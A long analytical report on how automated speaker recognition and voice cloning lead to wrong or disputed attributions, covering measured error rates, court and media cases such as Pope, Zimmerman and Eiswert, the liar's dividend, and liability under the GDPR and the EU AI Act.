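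The study doesn't measure the false alarm rate, which is how often the software would give a stranger a politician's name. The software ranked videos without deciding whether any of them was a match, and the researchers searched only for politicians they expected to find. A follow-up, *To Be Multimodal or Not to Be* (2026), uses the same 523 videos to develop software that detects whether a person is seen, heard or both, which could help prevent labels like those in the 72 silent videos.

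### How one wrong label becomes many

An archive that enrolled voices from summaries like the BBC's could make a cataloguing problem much larger by storing the wrong voices under a person's name. Suppose the radio archive enrolls X from five recordings whose summaries mention X, but only a reporter speaks in two of them. The software averages the five embeddings, so X's entry in the gallery mixes two voices.

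For simplicity, this example assumes that all recordings of one person have the same embedding, and that X and the reporter have a similarity score of 0.10. The threshold is 0.60. The archive holds 20 other recordings of X and 200 of the reporter. After the first search, the archive adds everything labeled "X" to X's entry to try to improve accuracy with more samples.

| X's entry in the gallery | Recordings of X | Recordings of the reporter | X's score | Reporter's score |
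|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct labels | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Two wrong labels | 3 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| After adding the search results | 23 | 202 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

With two of the reporter's recordings wrongly labelled as X, his voice scores just above the threshold for a match, so the software labels all 200 of his other recordings as X. Once the archive adds those recordings to X's entry, the entry represents almost only the reporter's voice. The software then rejects the real X and identifies the reporter as X with a near-perfect score.

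Reviewing only low-scoring matches would not catch this error. Testing the software against the archive's own labels would not catch it either, because both would identify the reporter as X. Real embeddings vary between recordings, so the change would be less regular, but it would be worst for the voices that an archive has recorded most, such as its presenters and reporters. INA's manual check stopped this process at the start, but the check would have to be repeated each time an archive enrolled voices from labels that nobody had checked against the audio.

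### Podcasts and council meetings

Some systems infer names from what people say, without using their voices. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) describes software that did this for 1.1 million podcast episodes from May and June 2020. The software collected full names from each episode's description and opening words, then classified each person as a host, a guest or neither. In a test, it was right for 88% of names.

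That figure covers only the role assigned to each name. The software matched each host to the first voice that said the host's name, and that voice might belong to a co-host or an announcer. Litterer and colleagues also found that the software listed the actor Ryan Reynolds as a host because a common advertisement introduced him as one, so a count of his podcast appearances would have counted advertisements.

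Speakers should be easier to identify in council meetings, because members of the public usually have to state their names before speaking. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 meetings in 115 California cities. They used diarization to separate the speakers and a language model to name them, then compared the results with hand labels for about 1,300 speakers. When both the model and a human labeler had found a name, the last names matched 74% of the time.

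In most of the mismatches, the model gave the speaker another real person's name rather than inventing one. If "most" means more than half, over 13% of these speakers were given somebody else's name. Such errors are harder to catch than invented names would be, because the wrong name belongs to someone who probably attended the meeting.

Martin and Venugopal then linked the names to voter and property records to study who takes part in local government. Mixing up a few residents' names would have little effect on the average age of speakers in 115 cities, but it would matter much more in a published transcript, where a tenant who asked for rent control might be named as the landlord who opposed it.

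*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) avoids part of this problem by labeling speakers only as officials or members of the public. In noisy meetings in Brockton, Massachusetts, the diarization error rate was 17–22%, compared with at most 6.8% in the other cities. Brockton's labels were still among the most accurate, because the software classified several clips of each speaker and took a majority vote. If diarization merges two residents, "member of the public" is still correct for both, while a single name would be wrong for at least one.

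Many parliaments publish an official record of who spoke, which most archives don't have. An operator could measure a system's error rate with little effort by comparing the names it assigns with that record. The result would apply to formal debates, where speakers take turns and the chair often announces them. The error rate would probably be higher for interviews.

### Meeting assistants

Office meetings are well suited to automated attribution because the participants are few and usually known. Microsoft's meeting-room product names employees who have enrolled their voices and labels everyone else "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. *Enable People Recognition on Teams Rooms* says that enrolled users' words are "accurately attributed" in transcripts and summaries, but gives no error rate. In a separate announcement, Microsoft warned that recognition may be worse in rooms without its specially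 designed microphones, but did not say by how much.

Sembly AI's *Why are attendees not always recognized as real names* lists background noise, overlapping voices and several open microphones as conditions in which its meeting assistant can fail. The company says a person should speak for at least two to three minutes to be recognized correctly, which is much longer than one short objection in an hour-long meeting. It doesn't say how often the assistant gives someone who speaks so briefly a colleague's name instead of no name.

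Veridas, which sells voice verification, publishes false acceptance and false rejection rates at different thresholds in its *Voice Biometry Performance Report*. The company measured them on its own collection of telephone speech in English and Spanish, and cautions that other audio formats may give different results. A customer can use the figures to choose a starting threshold but still has to test that threshold on its own calls.

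Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition*, written for customers of its cloud speaker recognition service, states that no single accuracy figure applies to every use. It recommends human review and tells customers to measure errors with their own recordings and speakers. It suggests starting with 50 speakers and 20 trials each.

A test of that size can reveal serious problems, but it is too small to rule out that the service often names the wrong person. Even if all 1,000 trials were independent, compared different people and produced no false matches, the true false match rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the service would match about 14% of strangers to someone in a gallery of 50 people, the most it allowed.

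### Two cloud services that closed

Microsoft has since shut this service down. It had already limited access to approved customers and certain uses, and its *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* announced a pause on all new registrations. The retirement notice, as Devicebase reproduces it, gives only the date, September 30, 2025. In *Azure Real-Time diarization* (Khinevich, 2025), a discussion on Microsoft's help site, a volunteer moderator explained that developers could still separate speakers but would get only labels such as "Guest-1". Neither the notice nor the moderator gave a reason. Microsoft still offers the technology in its meeting rooms.

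Amazon closed a similar service, Voice ID, on May 20, 2026. Call centers had used it to check whether callers were who they claimed to be. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said only that it made the decision "after careful consideration" (*Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter*, 2025). CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services* reported that the closure was one of several. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, but he was speaking as an outsider.

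Neither company gave voice cloning or high error rates as its reason for closing its product. Companies close products for many reasons, so the closures are weak evidence about accuracy.

Closures create a problem for anyone who relied on the services. Amazon's customers could not transfer their enrolled voices to the replacement it recommended, so callers had to enroll again. If an archive had used a service to name speakers and the service later closed, the archive could not repeat the comparison when somebody disputed a name. It would have only whatever scores and settings it had saved.

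### Prisons, intelligence agencies and asylum offices

Voice ID could also search for people who had not asked to be recognized. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, a call center could put suspected fraudsters on a watchlist, and the software would compare each caller with the list after ten seconds of speech. This is an open-set search, so a longer list gives every honest caller more chances of a false match. A falsely matched caller would probably never learn why the agent was suspicious.

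The Intercept reported in 2019 that prisons in several US states had enrolled the voices of hundreds of thousands of prisoners and used software to search recorded calls for them. Some systems also analyzed the voices of the people whom prisoners called, to find outsiders who spoke to more than one prisoner. A false match could therefore make it appear that a prisoner's mother had spoken to another prisoner whom she doesn't know. No false alarm rate for these searches appears to be public. Calls between relatives are a difficult case because their voices may sound alike.

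Intelligence agencies disclose even less. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency was searching intercepted calls for known voices in the 2000s. Wrong matches most easily outnumber right ones in searches like these, which cover enormous numbers of strangers. An agency can reduce the harm by treating a match as a lead to investigate, but outsiders can't check whether it does. Police practice is slightly better documented. The INTERPOL survey recorded which methods agencies used, but not how often they were wrong.

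Germany's asylum office has used software since 2017 to estimate which dialect an applicant speaks, mainly when the person has no identity papers. The software doesn't identify individual speakers, but it raises a similar problem because an official may treat its output as evidence that the applicant lied about their origins. Officials first put its accuracy at about 80%, and later at about 85% for the main Arabic dialects.

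Suppose 1,000 people apply, 950 of them truthful about their dialect and 50 not. If the software is right 85% of the time for both groups, its results will contradict the claims of about 143 truthful applicants and 43 untruthful ones. More than three-quarters of the applicants whose claims are contradicted would be telling the truth. The proportions in real cases are unknown. Even a correct result doesn't establish a person's nationality, because people on both sides of a border can speak the same dialect.

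### Who measures errors on their own recordings

Most error rates measured on the kind of material an operator handles come from research projects. INA and the Estonian researchers tested their software on broadcasts like those they wanted to label, Loweimi and colleagues used the BBC's archive, and Martin and Venugopal checked a sample of their own council transcripts. Germany's asylum office is unusual among government users in having a public accuracy figure.

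These studies don't report how often the software would misidentify a person outside the gallery, which is the error rate that matters most to that person. INA's test included only enrolled speakers, and the BBC study covered only politicians who were expected to appear. The Estonian result, with 7% of the named speech under the wrong name, is the most useful for an archive because it measures how often published names would be wrong. However, it comes from one news program, whose regular voices the software had learned over 12 years, an advantage it would not have with an archive of street interviews.

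Commercial vendors mostly leave it to their customers to measure how often the products attribute speech to the wrong person. Customers have the recordings but little reason to publish an unflattering result. A company that uses a meeting assistant would need someone to listen to a sample of its meetings and count the misattributed sentences. Without that count, neither the company nor the vendor knows how often the assistant names the wrong speaker.

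## Cases of wrong and disputed attribution

Court records and news reports show how wrong attribution can harm the person named, which error rates can't. They don't show how often such harm occurs, because courts and reporters deal with cases that somebody noticed and contested. In almost all the cases below, a person decided whose voice was on the recording, sometimes with a machine's help.

### Voice comparisons in criminal cases

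In 1985 a man raped a woman in Dallas County, Texas, and an anonymous caller left messages on her answering machine. At the 1986 trial of David Shawn Pope, a police officer testified that voiceprints of the messages matched Pope's voice and that the two voices could only have come from one person. According to *David Shawn Pope* (2018), a blog's account of the case, the officer had taken a two-week course and had two years' experience.

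The jury convicted Pope, and he received a 45-year sentence, according to the Innocence Project's *Dallas County Cases Where DNA Has Proven Innocence* (2007). In 1999 another anonymous caller told the district attorney's office that Pope was innocent. A DNA test then pointed to a different man, who was already in prison. Pope went free in 2001, after 15 years.

The Innocence Project's *Texas man marks 7 years of freedom* (2008) attributes the conviction to the voiceprint and to a mistaken eyewitness. Nobody can say how much each contributed, since the victim had identified Pope in court and police officers had also testified against him. The DNA test didn't show who left the messages, so it discredits the voiceprint only if the caller was the rapist. If the caller was not the rapist, though, the messages would have been poor evidence against Pope anyway.

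At George Zimmerman's trial, the judge kept doubtful voice evidence from the jury. Zimmerman, a neighborhood watch volunteer in Florida, shot and killed 17-year-old Trayvon Martin in 2012. A 911 call from a nearby house recorded someone screaming just before the shot. The screams would have supported Zimmerman's claim of self-defense if they were his and undermined it if they were Martin's.

Two newspapers hired experts to compare the voices. Alan Reich, working for *The Washington Post*, concluded that Martin had screamed. Tom Owen, working for the *Orlando Sentinel*, used voice recognition software as part of his analysis and ruled out Zimmerman. He told the newspaper that the software had given a 48% match, and that he would have expected more than 90% if both voices were the same man's. Central Maine reported that he said in court that the screams "don't match at all".

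But a few seconds of a man's screams would probably also score low against his own calm speech, so the likelihood ratio may have been close to 1.

Experts for the defense made similar objections. Hirotaka Nakasone, an FBI voice expert, testified that nobody could identify the person screaming. The usable sample was only two or three seconds long, according to Local 10 (2013), a Florida television station. Judge Debra Nelson excluded Owen's and Reich's testimony because she had seen no evidence that their techniques had been "tested and found reliable", according to HeraldNet's *Zimmerman judge*.

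The judge's order still allowed both sides to play the call and to question witnesses who knew the voices, as Legal Insurrection's *Zimmerman Trial* (2013) reports. Martin's mother testified that the voice was her son's, and Zimmerman's mother testified that it was hers, so one of them was wrong unless both men screamed. Martin's father had first told police that the voice was not his son's. The jury acquitted Zimmerman, and nobody has established who screamed. Newspapers had published the experts' conclusions more than a year before the judge rejected them.

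In 2016 police in Sudan arrested Medhanie Tesfamariam Berhe, an Eritrean refugee, and sent him to Sicily. Prosecutors there tried him as Medhanie Yehdego Mered, a people smuggler whose calls they had intercepted in 2014. The prosecutors had an expert compare the voice in those calls with Berhe's, but the comparison did not establish that he was Mered. People who knew Mered said that Berhe was not him, and DNA tests supported them.

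In July 2019 a court in Palermo ruled that Berhe was not Mered. It convicted him of a lesser offense, helping migrants to travel illegally, and ordered his release after three years in custody. Police had misidentified him before anyone compared the voices, so the voice comparison did not cause the mistake. It also failed to correct it, because the result was inconclusive and prosecutors could treat that as a limitation of the test and continue with the case.

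### A cloned school principal

On January 17, 2024, a recording began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. An Instagram account with 261,000 followers shared it. Listeners recognized the name, the voice sounded like his, and nothing in the posts gave them reason to doubt the attribution.

Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never made the remarks, thought somebody had used AI, and suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Eiswert had recently discussed not renewing Darien's contract. *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), published in The Baltimore Banner, describes how investigators found that he was right on all three points.

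Catalin Grigoras, a forensic scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated speech in the recording and concluded that somebody had later edited it and added background noise to make it more convincing. This analysis cleared Eiswert but could not identify the forger, so police traced an email account that had sent the recording to two teachers about 30 minutes before it appeared on social media. They needed nine months to get into Darien's phone, where they found searches for voice cloning. He had bought a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023.

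Because the clone was made from Eiswert's genuine speech, a voice comparison might well have matched him.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, acknowledging the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disturbing school operations. Newsday reported that Eiswert had lost his post immediately and received threats, and that police had patrolled his home. He later became principal of another school in the district.

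Eiswert also sued the school system. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, he alleged that it had removed him even though his union had told it that forensic experts thought the recording was fraudulent and possibly made entirely with AI. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the school system should have waited for an analysis or corrected the record sooner. The Baltimore Banner reported that court records did not give the terms of the settlement.

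### A judge who passed on a fake call

In 2024, a newspaper's editorial board asked Lauren Peffer, a candidate for a Florida county court, about problems in the judiciary. She mentioned a book by a former court employee, which she had not read. When the board followed up, she sent a link to an 18-minute recording that another lawyer had forwarded to her.

A recording appeared to capture a phone call between Lisa Munyon, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, and two justices of the state's Supreme Court. In it, a speaker who sounded like Munyon made crude remarks about a former chief judge. The Florida Judicial Qualifications Commission's *Notice of Formal Charges* (2025) calls the recording fabricated, "likely using computer manipulation or generative-AI". The commission acknowledged that the voices resembled the judges'. It based its conclusion on what the speakers said and how they said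 it, and its notice mentions no forensic test.

Peffer won the election and then had to answer the charges. In *Answer to Formal Charges*, Peffer (2025) admitted that she had heard the crude passage before sharing the link and did nothing to check whether the call was real. She said the fake was immediately apparent when she later listened without distraction. By then she had read in the charges that the call was fake, so her reaction is weak evidence of what a careful listener would have noticed in 2024. It does suggest that she could easily have checked the content, for example by asking any of the judges.

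Arnold (2026), in *Fla. Judge Faces Possible Suspension Over Bogus Recording*, reported that a disciplinary panel had recommended a 30-day suspension, a $10,000 fine and a public reprimand. The Florida Supreme Court approved the suspension on October 9, 2026, according to Law360's *Fla. Judge Suspended For 30 Days Over Bogus Recording*. Peffer, who had not made the recording, passed it on with three people's names to a newspaper that had asked her for evidence.

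### Proving whose voice a program copied

Unlike Eiswert, who needed to show that speech was not his, a voice actor whose voice has been cloned may need to show that an AI voice came from theirs. Several such disputes arose in China in 2026. In June the Beijing newspaper 新京报 asked a forensic laboratory whether an examiner could tell that an AI voice came from a particular actor. The interview, *声音鉴定专家：想证明AI语音源自某演员，仅凭声学分析难下结论* (2026), reports that acoustic analysis alone can hardly support that conclusion with current technology.

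For an ordinary voice comparison, the laboratory asks for at least five minutes of natural speech, preferably including the same sentences. It then chooses one of five conclusions, from "same speaker" through "no conclusion" to "different speaker". This can show a resemblance, but the actor wants to prove that a company used his recordings, and two actors may sound alike, as Kato's wrongly matched clones showed. One actor can also have many voices, so the output of a program trained on one voice might not match a sample of another. Zhang Zhen, a dubbing actor, showed the newspaper that he could imitate men and women, young and old.

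The laboratory said it needs other evidence, such as a record of the program's training data or its development history. Those records are the actor's best evidence, but the opponent, the company that built the program, usually holds them. The laboratory also said it cannot reliably detect the best synthetic speech or tell exactly which program produced it. It advises clients not to pay for an analysis if their only aim is to prove that an AI voice was trained on theirs. Complex cases can cost tens of thousands of yuan, according to the newspaper.

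The interview describes a difficulty common to these disputes but doesn't name an actor who lost a case because of it. It gives one laboratory's opinion, without error rates. Its reasoning is sound, though, because the sound of a voice alone doesn't show whether the voice was copied or is similar by coincidence.

### When the right name does the harm

A correct attribution can also harm the speaker. In December 2012 the French news site Mediapart published a recording of a man worrying about his account at the Swiss bank UBS, and identified him as Jérôme Cahuzac, the budget minister, who was responsible for fighting tax fraud. The recording dated from 2000, when Cahuzac's phone had apparently dialed a political rival by accident and the rival's voicemail captured Cahuzac's conversation with somebody else.

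Cahuzac denied, in parliament and elsewhere, that he had a foreign account. A police laboratory compared the voices, and in March 2013 prosecutors announced that its analysis strengthened the hypothesis that he was the speaker, but they did not say that it identified him. He resigned the same day, and two weeks later he admitted having an account abroad. A court later convicted him of tax fraud.

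The cautious wording did not hinder the investigators, because prosecutors could open a full investigation without a certain finding, and the case did not depend on the voice once they had other evidence. If the laboratory had claimed certainty, Cahuzac's confession would have made the claim look justified, even though the recording alone could not have supported it.

The voice comparison used in the Mediapart case, which exposed a minister who was lying about his taxes, would also work on speakers with better reasons to stay anonymous. Suppose the radio archive holds a 1980 interview in which an anonymous woman describes abuse by her employer, and she later becomes a local councillor. If the archive enrolls councillors and searches its old tapes, it may publish her name beside the interview. More accurate software makes this harm more likely because it is more likely to identify her correctly.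 Reviewers who check only whether a match is correct would approve this one.

### Genuine recordings called fake

In April 2023 a politician from India's ruling party, the BJP, released two recordings that he attributed to Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the state of Tamil Nadu. In the first, a voice accuses members of Thiagarajan's own party of corruptly amassing a fortune. Thiagarajan said that the recordings were fabricated and that voices are easy to clone.

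The news site Rest of World had specialists in synthetic media examine both clips. They judged the second genuine but could not reach a firm conclusion about the first, which was short and of poor quality. In May the state's chief minister moved Thiagarajan to another department. The first clip's authenticity is still unsettled, so the public does not know whether he gave a frank account of corruption or had one falsely attributed to him.

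A clearer case arose in Sudan the same year. In a leaked recording, the politician Mubarak Ardol and others spoke dismissively of the 2018 revolution. Ardol posted a statement saying that the recording was AI-generated, but Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, reports that investigators found it authentic. She classified 105 of the most popular comments on his post. About 91% expressed distrust of the statement, and only two commenters accepted it.

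Many commenters argued that the recording was too complex for AI, with local slang, inside jokes and two people talking at once. They were right about the recording, but their argument will get weaker as the technology improves. Others relied on Ardol's reputation. Mohamed's comparison with an actual fake suggests that commenters mostly judge the source. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a cloned call in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to discuss attacks on civilians. About 82% of 106 comments expressed distrust, but only about 10% of the themes she identified in those comments concerned AI. The most common theme was distrust of the presenter. Some commenters believed the recording was real and objected only to the presenter's description of it.

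These figures describe what popular commenters wrote, so they are weak evidence of Sudanese opinion in general. Mohamed's labels also combined distrust of a recording with distrust of the accompanying text. Still, people who judge recordings by their source may reject a genuine recording from an opponent as readily as a fake.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Convincing voice clones make this excuse more plausible, but it doesn't depend on them. In 2017 Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

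Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from claiming that a true story is false or a deepfake. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of one of four real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw a hypothetical response in which the politician made such a claim. The researchers measured support for the politician, belief in the scandal and trust in the media.

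The responses either stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore or tried to rally the politician's supporters by accusing political opponents of inventing the story. For comparison, other participants saw an apology, a simple denial or no response.

| Evidence of the scandal | Participants | Effect of a false claim that it was fake |
|---|---:|---|
| Written report | 11,820 | Raised support under both strategies |
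| Video | 3,467 | Mostly no gain; blaming opponents helped in one of two experiments |

With written reports, a politician's false claim gained more support than an apology or silence and worked at least as well as a simple denial. It worked on supporters of both parties, but it did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal and generally did not reduce trust in the media. Some participants may have wanted a reason to remain loyal more than they wanted to know what happened. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain in support.

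The weak effect against video is encouraging, but the video experiments had less than a third as many participants, so they could more easily have missed a small gain. The researchers also first submitted their paper in April 2022, before convincing clones were cheap and familiar, so participants today might doubt a video more readily.

None of the experiments used sound alone, the case that matters for an archive. An audio recording has more detail than a written report but lacks the face and surroundings that make a video hard to deny, so its effect might lie anywhere between those of text and video.

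Falsely claiming that a recording is fake may help a defendant even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a commander accused of giving an unlawful order could delay an international trial and force an expensive dispute between experts by saying that the audio was cloned. This is plausible, since the experts in the Zimmerman case gave evidence over three weeks without settling who the speaker was. But the argument is a prediction about incentives and does not show how often defendants have done this.

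### Corrections that don't catch up

A correction has to reach the people who heard the original claim. The recording spread within a day, but the investigation took more than a year to produce a conviction. When sentencing Darien, the judge said that Eiswert clearly had not made the recording, but that many people in the community would always see him differently.

Even a correct label can be lost when people copy a file. In March 2024 members of the Sudanese public made a recording that imitated Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, the commander of a paramilitary force, plotting with civilian politicians. It was known to be AI-generated, but Mohamed reports that people later shared it as authentic and that Sudan's national television helped to promote it. The label had been attached to one copy or post, and the others circulated without it.

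A wrong name in an archive could persist elsewhere after the archive corrects it. Suppose an archive labels a gardening expert's speech as X's and corrects the transcript a year later. A historian's book, a search engine's copy and another library's catalogue may still attribute the remarks to X. A later researcher who finds all three may take them as independent confirmation, although they all repeat one label. The archive can limit this only if it knows who took copies of the transcript and can tell them about the correction.

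Some harm remains after everybody accepts the correction. Seven years after Pope's release, no official record listed him as a rapist. But he was doing odd jobs and living quietly with his mother, and he said his years in prison had left him with post-traumatic stress, according to *David Pope, exonerated in Dallas County in '01, is still struggling* (2008).

### Mistakes by people and by software

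The table separates what people did in each case from what machines did. It leaves out the Chinese disputes, where the laboratory described a general problem.

| Case | Who attached the name | What a machine contributed | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | A police officer | Pictures of speech, which he compared | DNA |
| Zimmerman | Two hired experts, later relatives | A score for one expert | Nothing |
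| Berhe | Police and prosecutors | A comparison that did not confirm the name | DNA and people who knew the smuggler |
| Cahuzac | Journalists | A laboratory analysis that supported the name | His admission |
| Eiswert | Whoever shared the clip | The cloned voice | Forensic analysis and computer records |
| Florida judges | A website, then Peffer | Probably the cloned voices | The content of the call |
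| Thiagarajan | A political opponent | Tests for synthetic speech | Nothing, for the first clip |
| Ardol | People who shared the leak | Nothing known | Investigation of the recording |

Software produced the fake speech in the Eiswert case but did not attribute it to him. Owen drew a firm conclusion from a software score that meant little. A lower error rate for speaker recognition would not have prevented the harm in either case. Like Owen, the officer in Pope's case claimed more certainty than the tool, a spectrograph, could provide.

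None of these cases involved software naming a speaker and the name being published without a human decision. Software does misname speakers, as it did in INA's project on news broadcasts and Martin and Venugopal's on council meetings, but in both projects the researchers found the errors in their own results and report no harm to anyone named.

There seem to be few well-documented cases of harm from fully automatic labels. Such harm may be rare, because few organizations have yet published large numbers of automatically assigned names and many still have people check them. It may also go unnoticed. A person wrongly named in a transcript may never read it, and one who does may ask for a quiet correction without learning that software chose the name. An employer who finds the quotation in a search may reject an applicant without mentioning it.

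We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, and even a small risk per label could matter in a large archive. In the earlier example, where enrolled people spoke 1% of a million segments, the software produced 9,900 wrong names. If one wrong name in 10,000 led to somebody losing a job, we would expect about one such loss from the archive, and it might never appear in a court case or news report.

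## Who is legally answerable for a wrong name

Suppose the radio archive holds a 1998 recording of a public meeting at which a woman urges the crowd to burn down a hostel for asylum seekers. The software attributes her speech to a different woman, who is now a city councillor. The archive publishes the transcript, and a video platform republishes the clip under the councillor's name. The councillor wants the archive and the platform to remove her name and correct the record, and she wants compensation.

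In the European Union, her strongest claim is probably that the archive published inaccurate personal data. In the United States, she would mainly have to rely on defamation law, which protects most honest mistakes about politicians.

### Correcting the name in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable living person, even if the information is false. Article 5 requires an organization that controls personal data to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccuracies without delay, and to be able to show that it did. Article 16 gives the councillor a right to correction, and the archive normally has a month to respond. Article 18 lets her ask the archive to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks whether they are accurate.

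She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she may need some evidence that the name is wrong. In *Deldits* (2025), a case about a refugee's registered gender, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority may ask for the evidence reasonably required to show an inaccuracy. Council minutes that place her in another city that evening would be ideal. Even if she can offer only a denial, the archive may have nothing more than a similarity score, which is a poor basis for demonstrating that the name is accurate.

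The archive would do little to correct the mistake if it kept her name and changed the label to "The software matched this voice to the councillor". That sentence is true even though she wasn't the speaker, but many readers would still take it to mean that she gave the speech.

To get compensation under Article 82, she must prove that the archive breached the GDPR, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused it. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the damage doesn't have to be serious, but a breach alone is not enough. Distress and harm to her reputation can count as damage. The archive can avoid paying if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

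When the archive corrects the name, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the wrong one, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The councillor can also ask the archive who these recipients are. This would help her reach the platform, but not a historian who copied the transcript from a public website without telling the archive.

The platform is responsible for any headline it wrote naming the councillor. If it only hosts a clip that the archive uploaded, the EU's Digital Services Act generally protects it until it knows that the content is illegal, so she should send it a notice. However, in *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to escape its own GDPR duties. A user had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, and the court required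 the marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. Political opinions are also sensitive data, so the councillor could argue that the ruling covers a clip that falsely attributes them to her, but it isn't clear how far the ruling extends to video platforms.

The vendor is harder to hold responsible. If it only processes recordings on the archive's instructions, it is liable under the GDPR only for breaching a processor's duties or ignoring those instructions. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, but it applies only to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation, so the councillor would have a claim only if the episode caused, for example, a medically recognized psychological injury.

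Defamation and similar claims depend on national law. In 2024 a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information site responsible for wrongly reporting that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The site's software had matched a public notice to the wrong company. The site argued that the process was fully automatic, but the court replied that the site had chosen to use the software. An archive that blamed its software for a wrong name could expect a similar ruling there.

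### Enrolling a voice, and the exemptions for archives

The councillor may also object to the archive enrolling her voice at all. Under the GDPR, a recording of speech becomes biometric data only when technical processing produces something that allows or confirms a person's unique identification, as an embedding can. Article 9 then generally prohibits using that data to identify someone without explicit consent or another listed justification.

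One justification applies to data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The councillor made her speeches public, but she probably did not make public the list of numbers used to find her voice in other recordings. Another justification covers archiving in the public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. A national archive with a legal duty to preserve records is much more likely to qualify than a company that runs a podcast library.

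Article 89 also lets national law exempt archives from the rights to correction, restriction and notice to recipients if these rights would make public-interest archiving impossible or seriously impair it. This is justified because an archivist who corrects a wrong speaker's name in the minutes of a 1950 meeting destroys evidence of what people believed at the time.

That reason doesn't apply to a label that software produced this year. The archive can correct the name in its public catalogue without changing the original recording. It can also keep the wrong label in an internal log to help trace other errors by the same software.

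A broadcaster may instead rely on exemptions for journalism, which Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to provide where they are needed to protect freedom of expression. The exemptions vary by country, so the same label could lead to a GDPR claim in one and only a defamation claim in another.

### Is the label "remote biometric identification"?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes additional duties on high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines these systems by what they do, regardless of the technology or type of biometric data they use.

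An archive's software seems to fit this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list voice recognition that identifies public figures in public broadcasters' archives as an example of a high-risk system. The Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of its advice service, gives the same example. Telling people about the software would not make them actively involved. They would have to take part in the identification knowingly, for example by presenting themselves to a sensor, and the woman at the 1998 meeting did not.

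The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated May 19, are not binding law and may change. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

While lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, the European Broadcasting Union argued in its position paper *AI Act* (2022) that this classification was too broad. It said the classification would unduly burden harmless tools, such as those that suggest tags for an archive or attribute content to politicians by face or voice. The objection is reasonable for software that helps staff find a clip, but weaker for software that publishes names, because a politician could lose an election over a wrong one.

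An archive could also argue that its software only indexes old tapes and is therefore exempt under Article 6(3) of the Act. That article exempts some otherwise high-risk systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption can cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, and the Act's examples of such preparation include indexing and searching.

But a name goes further than most index entries. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a preparatory system may give a person general information but not a specific recommendation about the case. Software that adds a score or ranking is also unlikely to count as performing a narrow procedural task. By that standard, an archive has a weak claim to the exemption if it publishes the software's top name, and a better one if it shows staff possible matches for further research, although the software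 still ranks people.

The vendor would have to make this assessment, document it and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not apply if the software also profiles people, for example by using their speeches to predict their political behavior.

The table applies the draft's definitions to systems like those in earlier examples.

| What the software does | Probably remote biometric identification? | Reason |
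|---|---|---|
| Names living politicians by voice | Yes | It compares voices with a reference database |
| Finds recordings that match one politician's voice | Yes | A database can contain a single person |
| Labels turns "Speaker A" and "Speaker B" | No | It doesn't establish anyone's identity |
| Checks a bank customer's claimed identity | No | The Act excludes verification |
| Takes names from captions or conversation | No | It doesn't compare biometric data |
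| Searches for politicians who have died | Unclear | Biometric data cannot concern the dead, but living strangers may be on the tapes |

The fifth row shows that the definition isn't based on the risk of a wrong name. Martin and Venugopal's software, which named speakers at council meetings from transcripts, made many mistakes. If the councillor's name came from a system like that, the wrong label would harm her just as much, but the rules on biometric identification probably would not apply.

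### The two-person rule and its dates

Article 14(5) of the AI Act would help the councillor most. An organization that uses remote biometric identification must not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The archive could argue that adding a name to a catalogue is not an action or a decision about anyone. The councillor could reply that publishing a name is an action, and that it has damaged her. Her reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the wording is open to dispute.

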